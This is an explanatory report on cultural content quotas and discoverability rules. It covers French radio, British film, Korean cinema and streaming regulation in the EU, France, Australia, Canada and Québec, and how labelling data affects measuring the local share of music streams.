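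The regulator studied four major stations in 2019. Provendier and Victory report that the number of French-language songs the stations played had risen by 23% to 46%, and that very heavy repetition had almost disappeared. The study had no comparison group, but the rule directly rewards these changes, so it probably caused them.

The rule had a less welcome effect on the biggest hits. It discounts only French-language songs, so stations could still repeat foreign hits as often as they liked. The number of French-language artists in the radio top ten fell from three in 2015 to two in the first half of 2019, while the number of French-language songs in the top 100 rose from 33 to 46.

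The culture ministry gave different figures in January 2022 in *Quotas Radio France*, its answer to a written question from Larive, a member of parliament. On a panel of 42 stations, it counted 27 French-language songs in the top 100 in 2015 and 41 in 2020, and credited the 2016 law with the increase. It also said the 2020 figure was 41% higher than in 2019, which implies about 29 songs in 2019. By this count, nearly all of the increase came four years after the law, during the pandemic. The two counts may cover different stations, and neither is strong evidence that the law changed the top 100.

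Commercial stations oppose the rule because repeating hits is central to their business. Some repetition may also serve a cultural purpose. CNM notes that people listen to music stations for an average of 1 hour 49 minutes a day, so a new song needs many plays before listeners notice it. Spreading the quota over more songs could leave each with too little exposure to find an audience.

The 2016 law also lets a station reduce its quota by five percentage points in exchange for more variety. Among other conditions, more than 45% of its music must be new, and it must play no song more than 150 times a month during quota hours. These limits apply to songs in every language, so they avoid the imbalance at the top of the chart. Provendier and Victory found that stations using this option played more artists and more songs, though foreign songs seemed to benefit slightly more than French ones.

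French-language songs still get more plays each than songs in other languages. In 2024, stations in the panel studied by CNM played 32,445 French-language songs an average of about 83 times each, compared with about 60 times for songs in other languages. Some of this difference would probably exist without a quota, since French listeners may know and like the French hits better.

According to Burnod (2026, *Arcom / CNM*), the regulator and the music centre proposed no changes to the French quotas in July 2026 and left the matter to talks between stations and the music industry.

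### Fewer genres and less music

Perona (2010), in *How Broadcasting Quotas Harm Program Diversity*, argues that a quota can also reduce the range of music on the radio. In Perona's model, each listener likes one genre, wants a mix of local and foreign songs, and stays tuned only if the station plays enough of that genre. When a quota forces the station away from the mix listeners prefer, the station has to play more of each genre to keep its fans. Because airtime is fixed, the station drops the least popular genres.

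In the model, a station with total airtime *T* that spends *m* on each genre can cover *T*/*m* genres. Perona works through an example in which listeners would ideally hear equal amounts of local and foreign music. If *f* is the largest share of foreign music that the quota allows, the airtime needed for each genre grows by a factor of

$$\frac{2}{\left(\sqrt{f}+\sqrt{1-f}\right)^2}$$

A 40% local quota has no effect, because the station already plays 50% local music. A 60% quota requires about 1% more airtime per genre. An 80% quota requires about 11% more, which reduces the number of genres by a tenth. The loss of genres therefore seems small unless the quota is very high or listeners strongly prefer foreign music.

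Perona supports the argument with French figures showing that the average song got 3.3 plays a week in 1997 and 6.6 in 2005. But the quota was already in force in 1997, so the figures can't show what happened when it began. They also cover songs in all languages, and stations may have narrowed their playlists for commercial reasons.

Stations can also avoid part of a quota by playing more talk and less music, because the quota applies only to a share of the songs they play. If a station plays less music overall, a 40% quota requires less French music. Provendier and Victory describe a long decline in the amount of music on French radio, especially at peak times. Some people in the industry blame the limit on repetition, but competition from streaming could explain the decline just as well, and the review recommended a detailed study.

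### Cheap films made for the quota

When there are too few local works to fill a quota, companies may commission cheap ones. Korean film producers did this to earn import rights, and American companies had done much the same in Britain decades earlier. The Cinematograph Films Act of 1927 set minimum shares of British films, which began at 7.5% for distributors and 5% for cinemas and rose to 20% for both in the mid-1930s.

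American distributors therefore needed British films to go with their Hollywood ones. Many paid British studios to make short, inexpensive features known as "quota quickies", often for about £1 per foot. British production grew from a few dozen films a year in the mid-1920s to around 200 a year a decade later. The quota was based on length, so a cheap film that hardly anyone saw counted as much as an expensive one of the same length. Parliament added a minimum cost when it replaced the Act in 1938.

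The film historian Steve Chibnall has defended the quickies, arguing that many found an audience in provincial cinemas and that they gave directors such as Michael Powell regular work early in their careers. On this view, the Act helped build an industry even though many of the films made under it were poor. A minimum cost excludes the cheapest films, but it may also exclude good ones by directors who can't yet raise much money. It also doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the expensive ones.

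French radio offers a milder example. Provendier and Victory report that some stations encouraged artists to record in French in genres where almost nobody had done so. These songs also exist because of the quota, but a station that plans to play a song at busy hours has much more reason to make sure it is good than an American distributor had when it only needed to register enough British footage.

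Companies can also target the narrower categories within a quota. French stations had to play a minimum share of new talent, which at the time of the review meant artists without two gold records. Two stars who were each too successful to qualify could count as new talent if they recorded together. Provendier and Victory suspect this explains some unexpected duets.

### Local acts in international genres

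A quota can also change which kinds of music local artists make. *Faddists, enthusiasts and Canadian divas* (Richardson and Wilkie, 2013) shows how this could happen in a model of bands, record companies, radio stations and listeners. Each listener follows one genre. "Enthusiasts" buy records by new local bands, while "faddists" buy only from established bands, local or foreign. One record company in each genre signs new bands, some of which later become established.

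Listeners are more likely to buy records that they hear often. If *a<sub>j</sub>* is the airtime of band *j*, the probability that a listener chooses its record over the others of the same type is

$$x_j = \frac{e^{a_j}}{\sum_k e^{a_k}}$$

Without a quota, a station gives all established bands equal airtime. When a quota cuts foreign bands' airtime, the station gives that time to established local bands. It doesn't play more new bands, because listeners still want the same balance of new and established music. The established local bands sell more records, so record companies can expect to earn more from each band that succeeds, and they sign more new bands as a result.

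A 40% quota changes nothing in a genre that is already 80% local, but it doubles local bands' airtime in a genre that is 20% local. New bands can then hope for more airtime eventually in the genres that foreign acts dominate, so they concentrate there. Local music as a whole therefore sounds more international, even if no band changes its style.

In Richardson and Wilkie's model, a quota just strict enough to be binding makes listeners better off, because the additional bands give them more choice. However, a further requirement to play new music does not increase the number of bands. It raises the airtime of all new bands equally, so total sales of their records stay the same, and people listen less because the station is no longer playing the mix they prefer. The journal version, *Faddists, Enthusiasts and Canadian Divas* (Richardson and Wilkie, 2015), reaches the same conclusion about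 new music.

That last result relies heavily on the assumption that each genre has only one record company. Each additional new band the company signs takes sales only from its other new bands. If several companies competed, a new band could also take sales from a rival's, and a guaranteed place on the radio might well persuade a company to sign more of them. The paper doesn't test the model against data on which genres bands entered. The rise in foreign sales that Ferreira and Waldfogel found after countries introduced quotas would fit the prediction but has other possible explanations.

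The effect should also depend on how the law defines local music. Canada's quota doesn't require singing in a particular language, so a Canadian singer whose records sound American can help fill it. France's quota is based on language, so a French dance act that sings in English gets no help from it. According to CNM, after almost thirty years of quotas, only 7% of the new dance and electronic tracks that labels sent to French stations through the main promotion platform in 2024 were in French, compared with 77% for pop and rap. The quota therefore drew few, if any, French-language artists into dance music.

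### Counting by screen or by cinema

A company's freedom to move local works around depends on the period or the set of screens over which the law counts them. French stations gained some freedom in 2021, when the regulator began to judge compliance on a three-month average, so a strong month could make up for a weak one. In South Korea, a 2026 dispute was about counting local works across screens.

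Since the quota was cut in 2006, every Korean cinema screen has had to show Korean films on at least 73 days a year. *We’d Like to Show More ‘Odyssey,’ But… The 20-Year-Old Screen Quota Dilemma* (Back, 2026) describes the difficulty this caused for the IMAX screen at the CGV cinema in Yongsan, Seoul. Screenings of Christopher Nolan's *The Odyssey* were selling out there from 7:30 a.m. to 1 a.m. But by 20 August, the screen had shown Korean films on only 35 of the year's first 232 days, so it needed to show them on another 38 of the remaining 133, or about two days a week.

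Few Korean films are made for IMAX. Only three of the 30 films shown on the Yongsan screen up to then were Korean, so the cinema might have to use its most expensive equipment to show ordinary films. One proposal is to count days across the whole cinema instead of for each screen. A cinema with ten screens would then owe 730 screen-days of Korean films a year and could choose which screens to show them on.

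Back warns that Korean films could end up on certain ordinary screens. In an extreme case, a ten-screen cinema could meet its quota of 730 screen-days by showing only Korean films on two screens all year. The other eight, including the IMAX screen, would never have to show one. If the two were the smallest, Korean films would have 20% of the screen-days but a much smaller share of the seats. An aggregate quota on a streaming service similarly allows local works to be concentrated among some users, and a learned recommender could produce this result without anyone intending it.

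Counting by screen prevents this, but a cinema can still choose the days when it expects to sell the fewest tickets. The Yongsan cinema could show *The Odyssey* on its IMAX screen for as long as it sold out and leave Korean films for quiet autumn weekdays. The law could limit both kinds of shifting by weighting each screening by the number of seats and the usual attendance at that time of the week, much as CNM weights songs on the radio. The cinema could then meet its quota with fewer days of Korean films on the IMAX screen, as long as those days were busy.

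## What current laws require of streaming services

Most laws for streaming services set requirements measured in titles or money. Both are fairly easy to count, and a service can meet either kind of requirement without changing how it ranks works. A few laws also cover what users see, but they use words such as "prominence" or "discoverability" and don't set a number.

### Titles and prominence in the European Union

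The European Union's Audiovisual Media Services Directive covers on-demand video services such as Netflix, but not music streaming. Since a 2018 revision, Article 13 has required these services to fill at least 30% of their catalogues with European works and to give those works prominence.

The 30% quota applies to a service's catalogue. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2020, a film counts as one title, and so does a season of a series. A service that offers 5,000 titles in a country therefore needs 1,500 European ones, and it can meet the quota even if its recommender almost never shows them.

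The duty of prominence addresses this problem, but the directive doesn't define prominence or set a minimum level. Its preamble only suggests methods. A service could create a section for European works that users can reach from the home page, let users search for such works, or feature them in advertising campaigns. It could also reserve a minimum percentage of its promotional places, such as banners, for European works.

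A search option helps only people who are already looking for European films, whereas reserving a share of the banners for these films would show them to everyone who opens the app. Of these methods, the banner share is the closest to an exposure quota, but the preamble contains no percentage and countries do not have to use the method.

Many national laws repeat the duty or list similar methods. A French decree of 2010 was more specific. It required a "substantial proportion" of the works promoted on a service's home page to be European or French-language, and the service had to display them with images or trailers, not just titles. This was in effect a quota on home-page slots, although the decree set no percentage. The decree that replaced it in 2021 leaves more of the detail to agreements between the regulator and each service.

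National rules also have limited reach, because a service generally follows the catalogue and prominence rules of the EU country where it is established. France requires subscription services established there to offer 60% European works, including 40% in French. Netflix has its European base in the Netherlands, so the French percentages don't apply to it, even for subscribers in France. A strict exposure quota in one country's law would have the same limit.

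On 23 November 2026, the Commission postponed its planned revision of the directive to the first quarter of 2027, according to Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026). Any new duty is probably years away, because the previous revision took more than four years from the Commission's proposal in May 2016 to the deadline for national laws in September 2020.

### Spending requirements

The EU's home-country rule has an exception for spending. The directive lets a country require services based elsewhere in the EU to invest, but it must base the amount only on the revenue they earn from its own audience. France uses this power to make large subscription services spend at least 20% of their French revenue on European and French-language works, or at least 25% if they show films within a year of their cinema release.

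Australia passed a law in November 2025 that requires video services with more than a million Australian subscribers to spend either 10% of their total Australian expenditure or 7.5% of their Australian revenue on new local programmes in categories such as drama, documentary and children's television. The law doesn't regulate where those programmes appear in the app. A separate Australian law requires new smart televisions to display the apps of free-to-air broadcasters, but it doesn't affect rankings inside Netflix or Spotify.

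A spending requirement can still increase exposure to local content indirectly, because a company that has paid for an expensive series has a reason to show it to people. That reason is weaker if the company made the series only to meet the requirement, as American distributors did with cheap British films in the 1930s.

Canada's spending policy is the most detailed, and its future is uncertain. The policy, numbered 2026-96 and set out in the CRTC's *The Path Forward* (2026), would require online video services with at least $25 million in annual Canadian broadcasting revenue to spend 15% of that revenue on Canadian programming. The 15% includes a 5% contribution to production and news funds that the regulator ordered in 2024. Canadian broadcasters would have to spend 25%, down from 30–45%.

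The policy also sets how services with at least $100 million in Canadian revenue must divide the money they owe. A foreign service that earned $200 million in Canada would owe $30 million a year. At least $9 million would have to go to French-language programming, and half of that to new programmes made in partnership with Canadians who hold most of the copyright. The service would also pay about $3 million into a fund for channels of special public importance, such as those serving Indigenous communities, and this payment would count towards the $30 million.

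The CRTC still had to write these requirements into conditions for each service. In June 2026, the federal government told the regulator to back down and promised the industry $600 million in public money instead. The Motion Picture Association, which represents American streaming companies, and the US ambassador had objected to the policy, as Karadeglija (2026) reported in *Ottawa tells CRTC to change course on increasing streamers' financial contributions*.

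A letter filed in July with the Federal Court of Appeal, where litigation over Canada's streaming law was still under way, confirmed that the government planned to "eliminate" the payments (Global News, *Ottawa seeks to 'eliminate' streamers' Cancon base contributions*). The US Trade Representative said that Canada wouldn't "really get credit" for the change (Karadeglija, 2026, *Ottawa to 'eliminate' streamers' CanCon payments, provide government funding instead*).

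The services then stopped paying. Legree (2026) reported in *Streamers refuse to make scheduled ‘Cancon’ payments under Online Streaming Act* that the accounting firm handling the money had told production funds to expect no new transfers by the 31 August deadline. In *‘Nothing further to report’*, Legree (2026) found that another court filing showed Ottawa's position had not changed in September, after trade talks with the United States had collapsed.

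In November the government explained how it would divide the $600 million. The Canada Media Fund, which finances television and digital media, will get $213.4 million. Michael Geist, a law professor and longstanding critic of Canada's streaming law, writes in *Back-of-the-Napkin Cultural Policy* (2026) that the fund had expected about $56 million from streaming services under the 2024 order. He objects that taxpayers will now pay far more than the companies would have.

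The plan covers only the year ending in March 2027. The government had not issued its promised instructions to the CRTC by 10 November. A few days later, a spokesperson said the regulator could still impose some level of contribution, and the culture minister said streaming services would need to invest in Canadian content. The prime minister's office would not say whether it agreed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Federal government won’t clarify stance on possibility of future streamer payments* (2026). The 15% therefore remained a published policy in late 2026, but no service was spending money because of it.

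### Canada's discoverability policy

Canada has not made the same retreat on discoverability. On 21 May 2026, the same day as the spending policy, the CRTC published policy 2026-95, which is also part of its *The Path Forward* (2026), after 135 written submissions and a three-week hearing. The Broadcasting Act lets the CRTC impose conditions on how services present programmes to the public, including the discoverability of Canadian ones. The policy explains how the CRTC intends to use that power.

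The policy defines content as discoverable if services make it "available and visible to audiences", including people who are not looking for it. This goes further than a catalogue quota because a title that users can find only by typing its name would not qualify as discoverable.

The CRTC decided that it would be "premature" to set standard targets because there is no widely accepted method for measuring how visible works are on different services, and because services use their own definitions of Canadian content. A playlist of Canadian music, for example, may include songs that don't meet the legal definition.

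The CRTC, Canada's broadcasting regulator, will negotiate with each streaming service individually. Each service must measure how discoverable Canadian works are on its platform and how much people watch or listen to them, to set a baseline. It must then propose measurable commitments and work towards targets. After a public consultation, the CRTC will write the commitments into binding conditions for that service. The CRTC can change the conditions if the service's efforts don't work.

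The CRTC will review the whole system for the first time after three years of measurement and reporting, and may then set requirements for the entire industry. Even if services had begun measuring in January 2027, the review would not start before 2030.

The policy advises services to include Canadian works in ordinary recommendations, categories and playlists rather than confine them to Canada-specific sections. This is stricter than the EU directive, whose preamble lists a separate section for European works as one way to provide prominence. A separate section may help people who want Canadian films, but others can scroll past it.

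The CRTC also suggests, as an example, that services give Canadian channels and apps a percentage of their prominent advertising impressions. This is the closest the policy comes to a placement quota, but it does not specify the percentage, and it covers advertising for channels and apps, not the ranking of individual works.

### What the suggested measurements would show

The CRTC lists several things that services could measure, including the number of Canadian works in the catalogue throughout the year, the number of impressions those works receive, the click-through rate on those impressions, and how much people watch or listen to the works. Services could also set targets for viewing or listening.

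Impressions are the closest of these to exposure, but a raw count can be misleading. If a service grows from 100 million impressions to 200 million, and impressions of Canadian works grow from 20 million to 30 million, the Canadian count rises by half while the Canadian share falls from 20% to 15%. A raw count also doesn't reflect position in the list.

The click-through rate can move in the opposite direction from exposure. If a service shows Canadian films a million times in a month and gets 20,000 clicks, the rate is 2%. If it then shows them only 300,000 times, to people who already like Canadian films, it may get 15,000 clicks. The rate has risen to 5%, but exposure has fallen by 70% and fewer people are choosing the films. A recommender designed to predict clicks will tend to show the films mostly to people who already like them.

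Another difficulty is that a service that helps set its own target benefits from a low baseline, and poor data can produce one without any dishonesty. If Canadian works receive 20% of impressions but the service identifies only half of those impressions as Canadian, its baseline is 10%. Better labels would later double the measured share to 20% without changing what users see.

### The dissent over data

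Commissioner Bram Abramson agreed with the policy's general direction but dissented because the CRTC had postponed work on the data. Abramson pointed out that online services can identify a song from a hummed melody, yet they have no shared source of data on which songs are Canadian. The majority plans a voluntary working group on video data, with details to follow, and is considering music data separately.

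Abramson worries that each service will use its own definitions and measurements, leaving the CRTC to negotiate separate deals whose results nobody can compare. By the time it considers industry-wide rules, services will have built their systems around incompatible data, and those systems will be difficult to change.

The dissent proposed a schedule that would have given services and other companies 45 days to describe the data they already use to identify Canadian works. A working group modelled on the CRTC's telecommunications committees would then have produced three reports on video and three on music within three years. The first report on each would have covered how to label works as Canadian, the second how to measure consumption, and the third how to measure availability and discoverability.

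Even on this faster schedule, a common measure of discoverability would have arrived only around 2029, so the CRTC would probably have had to set its first conditions for services without it. But common labels for video would have been ready within about a year, and they would have kept a service from appearing to improve just because it discovered that more of its works were Canadian.

Abramson accepts that early standards can lock in mistakes, and that large companies may dominate a technical committee because they can afford to send experts. The majority's caution about targets is reasonable, since a badly chosen measure could reward the wrong behaviour for years. Its caution about labels is less convincing, because any version of the rule would need them.

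### Music services

The discoverability policy applies to both music and video, but when the CRTC published it, the commission was still considering more specific decisions on music in a separate proceeding. That proceeding began in February 2025 and also covers data about songs. The CRTC is building an open database to help services identify Canadian music.

Elsewhere, music services mostly face no rules of this kind. In January 2024, the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution calling for measures to make European music more visible on streaming services and for more openness about their algorithms. The same year, France introduced a tax on music streaming revenue that helps fund the national music centre but has no direct effect on recommendations.

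### Can the CRTC regulate an algorithm?

The Broadcasting Act forbids the CRTC from making a discoverability order that requires a service to use a specific algorithm or source code. The limit seems to apply to the method a service uses rather than the result. Ian Scott, then the CRTC's chair, told a Senate committee in 2022 that the regulator could ask services to change their algorithms to produce particular outcomes without designing the algorithms itself.

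On that reading, the CRTC could order a service to give Canadian songs 30% of exposure. The service could comply by selecting more Canadian candidates, raising their scores or reordering the finished list. An order to add a fixed bonus to every Canadian song's score would be much harder to defend, because it specifies part of the calculation. An order to publish the Canadian share of impressions would probably be safe, because it doesn't change the ranking.

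Critics of the law found this distinction unconvincing, since a service that must reach a given share will have to change its algorithm somehow. They are right about that, but the limit still lets engineers choose the method that least reduces the quality of recommendations, and the regulator doesn't have to rewrite its order whenever a service replaces its model.

The Act also limits the information the CRTC can demand. Services may have to provide audience measurements, but not information that could identify an individual. The regulator could check an aggregate exposure share without such information, but it would have to design a per-user quota carefully to check the results without learning who the users are.

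### Québec's law on French-language works

Québec's National Assembly adopted its own law, Bill 109, in December 2025 with support from every party. It requires streaming services to register with the province and make it easy to set their interfaces to French. It also lets the government regulate the presence, proportion, promotion and discoverability of original French-language works, according to *Why Ottawa Will Likely Join the U.S* (Geist, 2026). In late August 2026 the law was not in force because the government still had to create an oversight office and write the regulations.

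Geist argues that a required proportion is effectively a quota and would lead services to offer fewer English-language works. They might, depending on which way of meeting the requirement is cheaper. Suppose a service has 10,000 titles, of which 500 are in French, and must reach 10%. It could remove 5,000 English titles or add about 560 French ones. Adding French titles would keep many more subscribers happy, but a small service that couldn't afford the licences might remove English titles instead.

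This example assumes the regulations would apply to the catalogue. "Proportion" could also mean a share of home page slots or of all impressions, and only those versions would apply directly to what the service shows people.

The law may not survive in court. Geist considers it unconstitutional because broadcasting is a federal responsibility, and he expects the federal government to support a challenge if the law takes effect. A ruling against the law on those grounds would not prevent the CRTC from adopting a similar rule under federal law.

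### What the parties argued

Nearly everyone at the CRTC's hearing agreed that putting Canadian works in a catalogue is not enough for audiences to find them, but they disagreed about whether the regulator needed to order anything more. Supporters of enforceable rules included TLN, a multilingual broadcaster, and the Shaw Rocket Fund, which finances children's programmes. Some participants wanted services to give Canadian programmes priority on landing pages and in search results. The Directors Guild of Canada wanted services to report how their recommendations and promotions bring works to viewers' attention.

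Foreign services generally replied that they already promote Canadian works. If the CRTC imposed rules, they preferred conditions tailored to each service over general regulations. Apple, Amazon and Google added that detailed data requirements would be burdensome for companies operating in many countries and could interfere with their contracts with rights holders. The Canadian cable companies Rogers and Cogeco also opposed prescriptive rules.

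Neither side can show how large the problem is until services publish comparable baselines, which would make it easy to test the claim that they already promote Canadian works.

The public broadcaster CBC and the Directors Guild supported discoverability rules but argued that promotion should not take money away from making programmes. That risk depends on which measures a service chooses, because changing a ranking costs much less than producing a series, but a marketing campaign may not.

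The strongest opposition has come from the United States. The US government identified Canada's streaming law as a trade barrier, and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, raised Québec's law directly. When trade talks collapsed in August 2026, Canada's ambassador confirmed that the amount of French-language content on American streaming services was part of the dispute, although the United States denied that French was a concern.

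*Culture Off the Table?* (Geist, 2026) cites a Globe and Mail report that Canadian negotiators refused to include changes to the discoverability rules in a deal. Geist infers that the government will now give up mandatory payments to protect its power over how services distribute and promote culture. That would be a considerable change, because Canadian cultural groups have long treated payments as the foundation of the system.

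The difference also matters to American companies, because a spending requirement costs them money without changing their rankings, whereas an exposure quota could shrink American studios' audience even if complying were free.

The trade agreement between Canada, the United States and Mexico exempts cultural industries from most of its rules, but it lets the other countries retaliate with measures of equivalent commercial effect. Canada can therefore keep a discoverability rule but could face tariffs on unrelated goods in return. The more a quota changes what people watch, the larger the commercial effect the United States could claim.

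The CRTC said in late August that it would proceed with the discoverability rules, but Karadeglija reported that it had not set dates for its hearings. Unifor (2026), a union representing media workers, welcomed the decision and urged the government to bring in the payments as well. Collins (2026) reported in *Big tech sent a wish list to U.S. trade negotiators* that an industry group representing Amazon, Google, Apple and other technology companies had asked the White House to push Canada to scrap the entire streaming law.

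### How close the laws come to an exposure quota

None of these laws sets a minimum exposure share for a personalised ranking. The table shows what each one does instead, as of late 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Requirement with a figure | Rules on what users see |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 30% of titles | Prominence, with no minimum level |
| France | 20–25% of revenue; 60% of titles for subscription services established there | Prominence, with details in agreements with each service |
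| Australia | 10% of expenditure or 7.5% of revenue | None for individual programmes |
| Canada | 15% of revenue, but the government plans to remove the payments | Commitments that the CRTC has yet to set for each service |
| Québec | None yet, though regulations may set a proportion | Regulations may cover promotion and discoverability |

A regulator's agreement with an individual service could still include a numerical target, and Canada's system could produce several such targets before any general rule. These targets would be hard to compare if each service chose its own measure. Québec could act sooner if its law comes into force, because its regulations could set one proportion for many services. The province would then have to decide what the proportion measures and whether it is an aggregate or a per-user quota.

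## Deciding which works count as local

A regulator can't calculate an exposure share without knowing which works are local. A radio station has to check a few thousand plays a week, many of them repeats, while a music service has to label many millions of songs. Whether a song counts as local depends on the legal test.

### Tests of language, nationality and production

Under France's language-based radio quota, "Say My Name", a 2018 dance song by the French producer David Guetta, doesn't count because the guest vocalists perform in English and Spanish. "Balance ton quoi" does count, although the singer, Angèle, is Belgian. A French-language station in Canada could also count Angèle's song toward its 65% quota for songs in French, but not toward its quota for Canadian music.

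In a February 2025 consultation notice, the CRTC (2025) explained that it treats a song in two languages as French if more than half of the singing, measured by duration, is in French. It excludes syllables without meaning, such as "la la la", from the calculation.

Canada uses a points system called MAPL (music, artist, performance, lyrics) to decide which songs count as Canadian. According to the CRTC's *The MAPL system*, a song generally needs two of four points. It earns one point each for music composed entirely by a Canadian, a Canadian main performer, a performance recorded entirely in Canada, and lyrics written entirely by a Canadian. Permanent residents count as Canadian, as does anyone who lived in Canada for the six months before contributing to the song.

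The Canadian singer Bryan Adams had a worldwide hit in 1991 with "(Everything I Do) I Do It for You". He had written it with two foreign collaborators and recorded it abroad, so it earned only the artist point and did not count as Canadian. After a public argument about his music, the CRTC added an exception for songs recorded after 1 September 1991. A Canadian performer's song now also qualifies if a Canadian co-wrote it with foreigners and gets at least half the credit for both the music and the lyrics. The Griff, a student newspaper, describes an album by the Toronto-born singer The Weeknd that still had too many foreign collaborators to qualify.

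In its 2025 notice, the CRTC proposed a simpler test. It would drop the performance point, because the regulator has no reliable way to check where musicians recorded a song, and require two of the remaining three points. A Canadian share of at least 50% would be enough for the music or lyrics point.

Suppose a Canadian singer records a song in Los Angeles and gets 60% of the credit for the lyrics and 40% for the music. The song fails today but would pass under the proposal, with points for artist and lyrics. If a Canadian records an American song in a Toronto studio, the recording passes today with points for artist and performance. Under the proposal, a new recording like this would get only the artist point and fail. Recordings that already qualify would keep their status.

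The revised definition was apparently still undecided in February 2026, according to Fasken's *Canadian broadcasting regulation in 2025 and implications for the year ahead* (2026). When the CRTC announced a new music database that October, it still referred readers to the four-point test.

### Points for films and series

The CRTC (2025) adopted a new definition of Canadian films and series in November 2025. A production must earn at least 60% of the points available for the creative jobs it uses. In one of the CRTC's examples, nine points are available: two each for the director and screenwriter, and one each for the two lead performers, the director of photography, the composer and the picture editor. If only the director, screenwriter and first lead are Canadian, the production gets 5 out of 9, or 55.6%, which is below the threshold. Adding a Canadian composer brings it to 6 out of 9,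 which is enough.

A showrunner, the person in overall creative charge of a series, is worth two points if Canadian. Netflix told the CRTC that two of its Canadian series, *Wayward* and *North of North*, had non-Canadian showrunners. Hiring a non-Canadian showrunner appears to add two points to the total available but none to the score, so a series with 6 out of 9 would drop to 6 out of 11, or 54.5%, and fail.

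Bonus points could make up the difference, because they raise the score without raising the total available. Mondaq's *CRTC modernizes the definition of Canadian program under the Broadcasting Act* lists Canadian characters and settings among the ways to earn them. A comedy set in the Canadian Arctic, such as *North of North*, might therefore reach 7 out of 11 and pass.

Several people can share the job of director or screenwriter, as long as at least 80% of them are Canadian. A writing team therefore needs at least five members to include one non-Canadian, because three Canadians out of four is only 75%.

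The definition also requires Canadians to hold at least 20% of the copyright (The Canadian Press, 2025). Some productions need 80% of the points instead of 60%, depending on who owns the rights.

The European Union's test for films and series depends more on where people live and companies are based. People living in qualifying countries must do most of the creative and other work. Producers based in those countries must also make the film or series, control its production or, in some co-productions, pay most of the cost. A screenwriter's residence matters rather than nationality, so an American who lives in Paris helps a series qualify.

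The qualifying countries include European states outside the EU that have joined a Council of Europe convention on television. *The Crown*, an English-language drama that the London company Left Bank Pictures made for Netflix, therefore counts as European even though Britain has left the EU and Sony controls Left Bank. An American service can fill much of its European quota with British programmes, which does little to help a government that wants people to watch more shows in Danish or Greek.

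A government that mainly wants to protect a language needs a test like France's, which is also the easiest to apply because listeners can usually tell what language a song is in. A government that wants to support local writers and performers needs a test closer to Canada's, which requires information that listening can't provide, such as the composer's nationality.

### What services know about their songs

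In 2024, V42 Management Consulting held ten discussion sessions with the Canadian music and broadcasting industries for the CRTC. According to its report, *Industry Discussions on Canadian Content Definitions for the Audio Sector* (2024), representatives of streaming services said they handle hundreds of millions of files whose data do not include the creators' nationality.

Songwriters' names are often missing too. CRTC's *Staff Letter addressed to the Distribution List* (2025) asked companies and music organisations why. Part of the reason is that recordings and compositions have separate identification codes. A song can have one composition code and dozens of recording codes, one for each version. A service receives a recording, and it can't look up who wrote the words and music unless someone has linked that recording to the composition.

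Film and television have a similar gap. Companies told the CRTC that international registries give programmes identification numbers, but that no trusted source links those numbers to Canadian certification.

### One set of streams with three sets of labels

Matrosova, Louail and colleagues (2024), in *Do Recommender Systems Promote Local Music?*, measured how much the way music is labelled can change the share that counts as local. The streaming service Deezer, where three of the six authors worked, supplied the March 2019 listening history of 30,000 randomly selected users, 10,000 each from France, Germany and Brazil. The data covered about 4 million plays of more than 565,000 different songs.

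The researchers worked out each user's country from their IP address and counted a stream as local if the artist had the same country label. They used three sources of labels: Deezer's record of the country where each artist was mainly active, Deezer's record of the country the artist came from, and MusicBrainz, an open music encyclopedia that volunteers edit.

The table gives their results and adds a final column showing what the local share would be if every stream without a label were local.

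| Users and label source | Streams with a label | Local share of labelled streams | Local share of all streams | Local share if all unlabelled streams were local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France, country of activity | 76% | 50% | 38% | 62% |
| France, country of origin | 75% | 34% | 26% | 51% |
| France, MusicBrainz | 76% | 38% | 29% | 53% |
| Germany, country of activity | 60% | 40% | 24% | 64% |
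| Germany, country of origin | 62% | 30% | 18% | 56% |
| Germany, MusicBrainz | 69% | 33% | 23% | 54% |
| Brazil, country of activity | 41% | 48% | 19% | 78% |
| Brazil, country of origin | 36% | 37% | 13% | 77% |
| Brazil, MusicBrainz | 38% | 38% | 14% | 76% |

Suppose that a 35% quota applied to the French streams. Deezer could pass or fail on the same set of plays, depending on the labels used and whether the regulator counted unlabelled streams. With labels for country of activity, Deezer would pass whether the regulator counted only labelled streams (50%) or all streams (38%). With labels for country of origin, it would fail either way, at 34% and 26%. With MusicBrainz labels, it would pass if only labelled streams counted (38%) and fail if all streams did (29%).

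The two ways of counting make different assumptions about the unlabelled streams. If *ℓ* is the fraction of streams with a label, *p* the local share of those streams, and *u* the unknown local share of the rest, the true local share is

$$s = \ell p + (1-\ell)u$$

Leaving unlabelled streams out of the calculation assumes that *u* equals *p*, so that unlabelled music is as likely to be local as labelled music. Treating all unlabelled streams as non-local assumes that *u* is zero. Neither assumption is likely to be right. With the French MusicBrainz figures, the true local share reaches 35% if about a quarter of the unlabelled streams are local.

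Missing labels are an even larger problem in Brazil, where well over half the streams had none. Among labelled streams, either Brazil or France has the highest local share, depending on the source. Across all streams, Brazil's local share is the lowest of the three countries.

The French share is 50% by country of activity but 34% by country of origin, probably mostly because musicians move. The rapper Kaaris, for example, was born in Ivory Coast and grew up near Paris, so one source could reasonably list him as French and the other as Ivorian. Missing labels don't explain the gap, since both sources cover about three-quarters of the streams.

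None of the three sources matches a legal test, because they give the artist's country but nothing about the writers or the language. In the study's list of the ten songs that French Deezer users played most, seven are by artists whom MusicBrainz labels as French and six are in French, but only five are both. Guetta's song is one of the two by French-labelled artists that are not in French, and Angèle's "Tout oublier" is the one song in French by an artist without that label.

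Some labels are also wrong or missing, and not at random. A similar list for another website gives the Norwegian band a-ha the country code for the Netherlands. MusicBrainz had no genre for Jul, a French rapper who was among the most-streamed artists on Deezer in France. If volunteers know less about some genres, a quota that relies on their labels will undercount local artists in those genres.

The percentages describe what people played, whether they chose the songs themselves or Deezer recommended them, so they measure neither exposure nor the local share of Deezer's recommendations. A regulator would calculate exposure from records of what the service showed, but it would need the same labels.

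### Do recommenders favour local music?

Matrosova and colleagues also tested whether recommenders suggest more or less local music than people already play. For each user, they subtracted the local share of the user's listening from the local share of the recommended songs, then averaged the differences across users. If 40% of the songs someone plays are local and three of ten recommended songs are local, the difference is −10 percentage points. The measure counts every place in the list equally, so it captures local music's share of slots rather than its share of exposure.

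Lesota and colleagues used this measure in 2022 with data from Last.fm, a website where people record the music they listen to. The data covered about 13,000 users in 20 countries in 2018 and 2019. They tested two kinds of recommender, each of which suggested ten songs. NeuMF, a neural network, recommended less local music than users played. ItemKNN, an older method that looks for songs with similar audiences, recommended more local music than users played in most countries.

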